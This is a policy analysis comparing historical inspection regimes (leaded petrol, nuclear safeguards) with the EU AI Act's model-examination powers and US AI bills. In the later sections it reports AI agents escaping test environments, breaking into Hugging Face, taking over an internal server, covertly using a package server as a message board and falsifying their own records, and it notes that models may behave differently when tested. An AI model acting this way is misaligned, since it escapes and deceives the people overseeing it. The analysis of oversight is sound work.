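Tetraethyl lead prevents knocking, in which petrol ignites too early in an engine. It went on sale in the United States in February 1923, although scientists had already warned the federal Public Health Service that it could endanger the public. In October 1924, five workers who made it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some after becoming violently delirious, and about 35 others were poisoned.

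The deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it. The argument soon moved to what small amounts of lead in exhaust would do to everyone else over many years, which the deaths did not show. In February 1925 a physiology laboratory at Yale University (1925) urged the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, to appoint an investigating commission as soon as possible, complaining that New York's Public Health Council had in effect just approved the fuel.

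The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline for 20 May 1925. He could bring people together and publish their views, but he had no power to ban the fuel or inspect the plants. The contents page of the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, as the first speaker after the officials. General Motors co-owned the Ethyl company, which sold the lead additive.

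Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the industry, said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if somebody showed that it was dangerous, but would not give up such a valuable product because of opinions. This position is reasonable if critics can get the evidence, because no company can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, and society would lose a good deal by banning everything that somebody suspects. In 1925, though, getting the evidence would have meant following many people for years, and no public body had the money or authority to do that.

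Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven outside experts studied drivers and garage workers in Ohio. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer or wider use might reveal harm it could not yet see. According to the US Public Health Service's published record, the committee also called for further investigations under the Surgeon General's supervision, but Congress did not fund them. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next forty years most research on the effects of lead came from Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati.

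Kehoe's work had a flaw that an independent laboratory might have caught. To learn how much lead people carry naturally, he tested villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic. He found lead in their bodies and took this as proof that lead is a normal part of human biology, even though he had also found lead in their dishes, which he did not treat as the likely source. A poison's effects are easy to miss when everybody in a comparison has already absorbed it. Kehoe argued that the body coped with ordinary amounts and that only much larger doses, mainly in factories, caused illness.

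The challenge came from outside the field, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had measured tiny amounts of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead in the air and on his equipment kept spoiling the measurements, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began to ask where the contamination came from. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as was natural. The levels Kehoe had measured were typical, but not necessarily natural or safe.

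Patterson and his colleagues measured lead in snow and ice from Greenland. Snow traps lead from the air and each year's snowfall buries the last, so old ice shows what the air once contained. They found at least 200 times as much lead in snow from the 1960s as in ice from about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. Patterson did not need Ethyl's permission to do this work because the lead had spread as far as Greenland. After his 1965 paper, he lost research funding from the Public Health Service and the oil industry's trade association. According to the page *Ethyl lead gas history*, 50 years passed between the early controversy and any effective challenge.

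New cars needed catalytic converters to meet pollution limits, and lead ruins them, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finally required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. It also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce the average lead content of their petrol. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order and held that, contrary to Kehoe's rule, the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without first proving that harm had occurred.

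The reductions in petrol lead then provided much of the missing proof. A national health survey found that Americans' average blood lead fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. In 1985 the EPA lowered the limit on lead in petrol by about 90%, to take effect within a year, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Average blood lead for people aged 1 to 74 dropped from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 2.8 in 1988–91. The reduction in petrol lead was probably the largest cause, though manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years.

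### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether they comply. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then count and measure it, seal containers and install cameras to see whether any goes missing. They work with agreed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

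Before the 1990s, nuclear inspectors normally visited only agreed points within declared facilities. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but they had never used this power to look for a secret site. The system was good at detecting whether a state had diverted declared material but poor at detecting undeclared material.

Iraq took advantage of limits on where nuclear inspectors could go. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

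After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, backed by sanctions and the threat of force. Iraq at first denied having a uranium enrichment programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment out of a military site at Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme the following month.

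North Korea soon exposed another weakness, the inspectors' inability to follow evidence from declared sites to other sites. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from the country's declared facilities and concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the treaty.

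In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each state can sign in addition to its existing safeguards agreement. A state that signs must declare much more, including research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare these declarations with trade records and satellite images, so making a false declaration is riskier than saying nothing was before the protocol.

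The protocol also created *complementary access*, which allows visits beyond routine inspections. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a declared nuclear site to check for undeclared material or activity. They can visit other declared locations, such as a component factory, to resolve a question or inconsistency, but usually have to let the state explain first. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the state cannot provide access to an undeclared place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

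The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a site and want to see another building there, they can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Two hours is too short to dismantle a large machine, and microscopic uranium particles can remain on surfaces even after cleaning. Under "managed access", the state can cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets or weapons-related information, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

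Around 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Signing is voluntary, and a state that signs may later stop applying the protocol. Iran stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. Inspectors also still depend on others to tell them where to look. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had signed. It is hard to say how many secret programmes the protocol has prevented, because there is nothing to find when a state is deterred from starting one.

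### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkali works | Landowners' complaints and lawsuits | About 40 years from early complaints to the 1863 Act | Entry without notice; sampling of flues | Hydrogen chloride fell; hydrogen sulphide got worse |
| Asbestos | A hospital case in 1928, then a factory survey | 33 years from the first official warning to regulations | Entry to factories; power to prosecute, rarely used | Less dust in factories; many users of asbestos unprotected |
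| Leaded petrol | Worker deaths in 1924; later, independent measurements and the needs of new cars | About 50 years from the deaths to federal limits | None for the Surgeon General in 1925; the EPA could later limit lead in fuel | Average blood lead fell by 78% |
| Nuclear safeguards | Discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 | Six years from discovery to the protocol | Routine visits to declared sites; wider access under the protocol | Undeclared work is harder to hide in states that sign |

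People wrote about these cases because the suspicions turned out to be right. Bartrip's complaint about hindsight applies here, since a history of unfounded scares would make early inspection look more like a waste of money. The cases are therefore better evidence about how to design inspections than about how often inspections will find something.

The clearest design lesson is that a statute should allow inspectors to follow evidence beyond the places and activities the legislature had in mind. Under the earlier regimes, much of the danger lay outside what inspectors covered. Alkali inspectors could not at first act on gas rising from a brook, asbestos inspectors concentrated on manufacturers, and nuclear inspectors kept to declared buildings.

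Inspectors need an open-ended mandate as well as access. The officials who toured asbestos works before 1928 were close to the evidence, but they had not been asked to compare workers' health across factories. The inspectors who counted fuel at Tuwaitha were also close to the evidence, but they were checking Iraq's accounts for missing fuel. Inspectors who are asked only to confirm what a company has declared could miss evidence in the same way, even if they work on site.

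An industry agrees to a standard faster when it helps write it. The alkali and asbestos trades both quickly agreed to rules that relied on equipment the leading firms already had or were developing. This is a sensible way to start, but it makes later revision important. Smith's reports helped Parliament tighten the alkali law within 11 years, but the asbestos regulations stayed largely unchanged until 1969, by which time other researchers had linked asbestos to two kinds of cancer.

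Industries tended to deny harm in similar ways. A St Helens manufacturer claimed that chlorine gas gave his workers vigorous health and blamed their congested lungs on drink. Kehoe called lead natural. According to Gee and Greenberg, Turner Brothers, a large asbestos company, commissioned Doll's study of its workers, and its directors then tried to suppress his finding that long-exposed workers had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. Companies also predicted economic ruin or, with lead, claimed that there was no alternative. A company with a safe product would deny harm too, so legislators can learn very little from a denial. It matters more whether anyone outside the company can examine the evidence behind it. For lead and asbestos, companies ran or paid for much of the research, and independent work changed the argument.

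Parts of this history apply poorly to AI. Acid and lead escaped into the environment, so Smith could sample a flue and Patterson could drill into ice, but a model's behaviour during internal use may leave no trace outside the company. Nuclear inspectors can rely on particles that survive a hurried clean-up, whereas an AI developer given two hours' notice could delete or alter a digital record unless the law required it to keep a secure copy.

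AI also changes much faster. Leblanc works used much the same chemistry for decades, and an enrichment plant takes years to build. A six-year wait between discovering a gap and closing it would span many generations of AI models. This speed has some advantage. Merewether had to find people who had breathed dust for 20 years, while someone who checks a developer's logs may find a fault on the day it occurs.

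The lack of an agreed measurement may be the hardest difference to overcome. Two competent chemists testing the same flue should get nearly the same result, and inspectors in any country can agree on whether they have 8 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is. Test results depend on the tasks chosen, the tools the model can use and how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Inspectors and developers would have to agree on what to measure before they could apply a figure such as 95% in an AI statute.

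## The European Union's power to examine models

The European Union's AI Act entitles officials to test an AI developer's model even if the developer objects. The Act places its strictest duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". These providers must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

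The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that as late as May, European regulators depended on companies volunteering access.

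### From a question to a fine

The usual first step is a *request for information* under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents that a provider must keep about its model, and any other information needed to check compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

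In an *evaluation* under Article 92, either the AI Office or independent experts appointed by the Commission test the model. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, gives two grounds for this. The office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk to the EU from a model in the systemic-risk class, without requesting information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. Before requesting access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

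An investigation of systemic risk may begin with a *qualified alert* from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office can also investigate without an alert, because Article 92 mentions alerts as a particular occasion for an evaluation but does not require them.

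Article 93 lets the Commission require changes where "necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to meet its obligations, or to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can also tell the provider to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The text adopted in 2024 does not require a prior evaluation for market restrictions, which is odd because they are harsher than risk reduction. A provider may avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

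Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose one only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's main rules, ignored an information request, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a required measure. If a provider refuses access, officials may also be able to keep the model off the European market, but they cannot seize a copy and test it themselves.

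### What access to a model can include

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July to supply the details, is much more specific. Officials may ask for the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. They may ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it, and to have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The regulation does not set even this as the maximum.

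The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider cannot grant access but make it too slow for the tests to finish.

The European Union's power to examine models could give officials deeper access than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI, where the investigators could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face breach. An examination under this power resembles an embedded assessment, except that the provider cannot refuse it.

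The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging that could track or record the officials' work, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the testers' prompts would learn what worried them, and might train the model to do better on those questions. But if the weights leaked soon afterwards, investigators would have fewer records to help them establish whether a tester was responsible. The regulation addresses the risk of leaks partly by requiring outside experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

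These rights of access relate to a model, but an inspector may need to see more than that. For example, the package server that OpenAI's agents used as a message board is not part of the model and may not count as infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission could request the server's records under Article 91, but it would first need to know that there was something to request.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts between that expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share, and whether the expert has done evaluations for the Commission before. The expert has to declare any interests, and the provider can raise concerns about the choice. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission can end the appointment if a material change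 casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

A strict ban on experts with past developer contracts would exclude many of the people who know the work best, because outsiders have so far gained deep access by agreement with developers. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, as a member. The Commission can appoint panel members directly, without its usual open call, but it would have to weigh any recent contract between METR and the company it wanted to examine.

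### Deadlines and interim measures

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The 21-day minimum does not apply to requests for information or model access, for which the Commission sets a deadline each time. The provider can also see the documents behind the findings, although the Commission may redact business secrets and allow only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to see the full file.

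The Commission has five years to impose a fine after the conduct it penalises. Each information request, request for model access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. These limits are generous, but a fine imposed several years later would do little about a model that the provider had already replaced.

Under its regulation, the European Commission can take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as stopping a provider from making a model available. The Commission must first find that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement (a prima facie finding) and that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It can also use its information and evaluation powers before opening proceedings.

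A provider might challenge an interim ban in court. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, itself contains an interim power. For AI models, the power instead appears in an implementing regulation, which cites as its basis two provisions on detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that such arrangements cannot include a new power to block a model. No court has ruled on this.

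### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first information requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In some requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Office sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

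The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not asked every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

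Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems (products such as chatbots), a company does not have to answer a simple request, but Mondaq describes no such exception for models. The title made little practical difference, since Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers.

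By then the Commission wanted to know more about the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and both companies had filed incident reports. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor new models. Virkkunen told the experts about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

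On 6 November, nearly four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

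Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Written questions cannot reveal what a company does not know, but an evaluation with access like an employee's would at least let officials look for themselves.

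The Commission does not appear to have opened an evaluation under Article 92. In November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Later that month, Uuk summarised an open letter that urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. His summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting mentions no consultation about an evaluation, and the next meeting is due in early March. But Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation or to consult the Board at a scheduled meeting, so an evaluation could have begun without the public knowing.

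An evaluation would also need staff. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, has questioned whether the office has the technical teams and political support to act quickly. The negotiations over Anthropic's Mythos took months, which suggests that political support may matter as much as a regulation's wording.

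### Models still in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. Anthropic's incidents and the attack on Hugging Face happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. A model counts as "put into service" when a provider supplies it for use, and Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to apply this definition to an escape. Four MEPs, including Benifei, also read the Act as excluding testing, but they want legislators to close the gap. They say the gap leaves Europeans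 at the mercy of dangerous experiments, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the European market. In Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*, Virkkunen went further, saying the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models.

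Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The Act withholds the exemption from "testing in real-world conditions", which it defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a sealed test is not taking part in such a trial. The Commission has a stronger argument from the Act's purpose. Legislators told providers to address loss of control, and a rule that left out the most obvious example of it would protect people poorly. The EU's Court of Justice would have to decide between the two readings.

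The exemption covers only activity before release, so a provider that runs new tests on a model already on sale in Europe could not easily rely on it. The Commission can also ask how a provider manages the risks of its released models, and the answer may reveal much about the security practices it also uses for unreleased ones.

OpenAI might also object on grounds of timing, because the attack came in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission could more easily justify asking about those events than fining OpenAI for them, particularly if it needs the answers to judge the company's current practices.

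Even if its interpretation prevails, the Commission can act only after an agent has escaped and affected the European market. The AI Office would have had no right to examine OpenAI's unreleased model in May, when staff first noticed the message board. A legislature that wants officials to find such a fault before an attack needs a law that explicitly covers testing and internal use.

### Why officials cannot enter the building

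Article 69 of the Digital Services Act lets Commission officials enter the offices of a very large online platform or search engine, examine and copy its records, and seal rooms during the inspection. They can also question staff and demand explanations of the company's algorithms and computer systems. If the company resists, the member state where the office is located must help the officials, using the police if necessary.

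For general-purpose models, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let officials demand documents and access to the model, but officials cannot enter an office or compel an employee to answer questions in person. The implementing regulation mentions "internal access", which describes a way of reaching the model. An official might try to read the phrase as permission to work on site, but an implementing regulation is a weak basis for a right of entry that the Act does not provide.

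Mondaq reports that Article 75a allows the AI Office to inspect premises and conduct interviews when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive authority. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that these include systems from the same provider as the underlying model. ChatGPT is one such system, because OpenAI builds it on its own models. The AI Office might therefore be able to enter an OpenAI office to investigate ChatGPT but not the model behind it. It is unclear how much officials could ask about the model once inside.

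A legislator could copy Article 69 into the rules for models, but the leading American developers do much of their work in the United States, where European officials have no right to enter a building. Remote access to a model does not depend on where its developer is, and a company that wants to sell in Europe has a strong reason to grant it. The power in Article 92 may therefore be more useful against a foreign developer than a right of entry. Officials using it would still miss things they might notice by talking to staff or following evidence from one team to another.

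Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Hungary proposed going further in a paper that preceded a December meeting of EU digital ministers. The paper calls for compulsory independent evaluators inside frontier developers' laboratories. To apply this to laboratories in California, the EU would probably have to make admitting the evaluators a condition of selling models in Europe.

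## Powers and proposals in the United States

No American AI law lets American officials enter the laboratories that are closed to European officials, most of which are in California. State laws require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and the federal government tests models that companies agree to submit. Several bills in Congress would go further, mainly by sending in private verifiers or making developers hand over models before release.

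### State laws and two California bills

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations (the individual calculations in a training run). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the commitments in a large developer's safety framework are legally binding and that breaking one can cost up to $1 million. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 gives the office no right to test a model.

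The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' experiments with falsifying their own records fit that category.

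*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The description is more accurate about trust than about verification, because California can punish false statements but would have to rely mostly on information from the companies to detect them. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

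New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to SB 53, except that it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires more detailed safety frameworks. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The department also supervises banks, so it has staff used to examining a company's internal files, but RAISE gives them no more ways to check a developer's risk summaries than SB 53 does.

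Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in spring 2026, requires an annual outside audit. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the audit the bill's main distinguishing feature. Illinois bills passed before June take effect the following January unless they set another date.

Two California bills from 2025 cover those who would certify or audit AI. SB 813, as first drafted, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over harm could cite its certificate in its defence. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits. Neither bill would require developers to admit inspectors. The legislature had until 31 August 2026 to pass the bills, and either would have to start again if it failed, so anyone relying on them would need to check whether they passed.

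| Measure | Who is covered | Who checks | What they see | Start or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers at 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Much the same, in more detail and sooner | 1 January 2027 |
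| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A private auditor, hired every year | Evidence of compliance | Passed in 2026; January 2027 by default |
| California, SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Private bodies approved by the state | Whatever the body's approved plan requires | Introduced in 2025 |
| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state agency | Auditors' enrolment details | Introduced in 2025 |

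None of these measures gives state officials the right to enter a developer's offices or demand access to its model. A state attorney general can still subpoena records under general law, as Alabama's did in August.

### Federal testing and the suspension of Fable 5

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provide for access to models before and after release. No statute requires developers to sign such agreements. In May 2026, NIST announced a task force of several agencies to test leading models before their public release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier policy.

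President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave a role in testing AI models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the NSA must develop a classified method for measuring the cyber capabilities of commercial models. Developers may submit a model up to 30 days before its wider release. A secret test is harder to train for, but developers cannot know in advance what result the government would accept.

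The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk. The administration's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which lasted until 1 July, is hard to reconcile with that limit. The order cannot have been the legal basis for the suspension, so the administration would have needed a statute. The laws on exports and national emergencies give a president wide powers, but Congress did not write them for AI testing, and they do not set out what a developer must prove to get its model back on the market.

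The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The center proposes letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. The suspension also shows that a government able to stop a model may not have the power to examine it, since officials blocked Fable 5 when no AI law entitled them to inspect Anthropic.

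The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies only to provide evidence, in the form of documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Its October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic rest on its general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so its questions must concern matters such as what a company told customers about its security.

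Courts usually enforce agencies' demands for company records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand falls within the agency's authority, is reasonably definite and seeks relevant information. So in principle, if the FTC had known there was something to ask about, it could have asked OpenAI about its test environments in May.

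### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as saying that policy for such a transformative technology will last only if both parties write it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because it ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

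The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
- For a *very large* one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

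Each tier keeps the duties of the tier below. The large tier depends mainly on spending, so it would cover a heavily funded laboratory with little revenue so far, which California's $500 million revenue test might miss. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the regime and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Being unable to lower them is a weakness if training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model might then need fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

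The bill would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The verifier would have the more demanding job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage through, for example, weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control.

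Both the auditor and the verifier get timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. It has less freedom with the verifier, because its security rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report must also describe any material limit on its access, so officials would learn that the company had withheld something. These reports are due at least every six months and must cover internal use.

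Officials would learn about developers mostly through these reports. The bill gives them no right to enter a developer's premises or test a model themselves. They could read a verifier's unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, and could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. The text is less clear about the annual audit. One clause gives the under secretary a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of whatever it has redacted. Congress should settle which applies.

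The bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach better than SB 53 does. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured, and makes no general exception for tests. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has happened. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so on one reading it would have had until 23 July to report. But its staff had found signs on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. If the 72 hours ran from then, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack began. An assessor could hardly have finished an inspection in those three days, but OpenAI would have had to explain what happened on the server to someone outside the company.

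The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, and it could be renewed with new findings. The developer could get a hearing within the Commerce Department and then go to court. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison.

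This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented a repeat of the Fable 5 suspension, but an administration could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason. The Secretary would also need evidence of an imminent risk to issue an emergency order, but the bill leaves the Secretary to get it from the developer's reports and from verifiers the developer has hired.

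*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, points out that the new bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections, which might have helped. The bill still has a confidential channel through which the public can report incidents, but it would not protect an employee who used that channel.

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The ban on auditing rules covers any requirement that a developer give outsiders access to its model, weights or source code for assessment, so a state could not pass its own inspection law for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might let a state argue that a law already in force survives.

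Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she outlined a version that would displace only less protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and she might go ahead without him. By late November she had published an outline but no bill text.

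### Review before release, and an off switch

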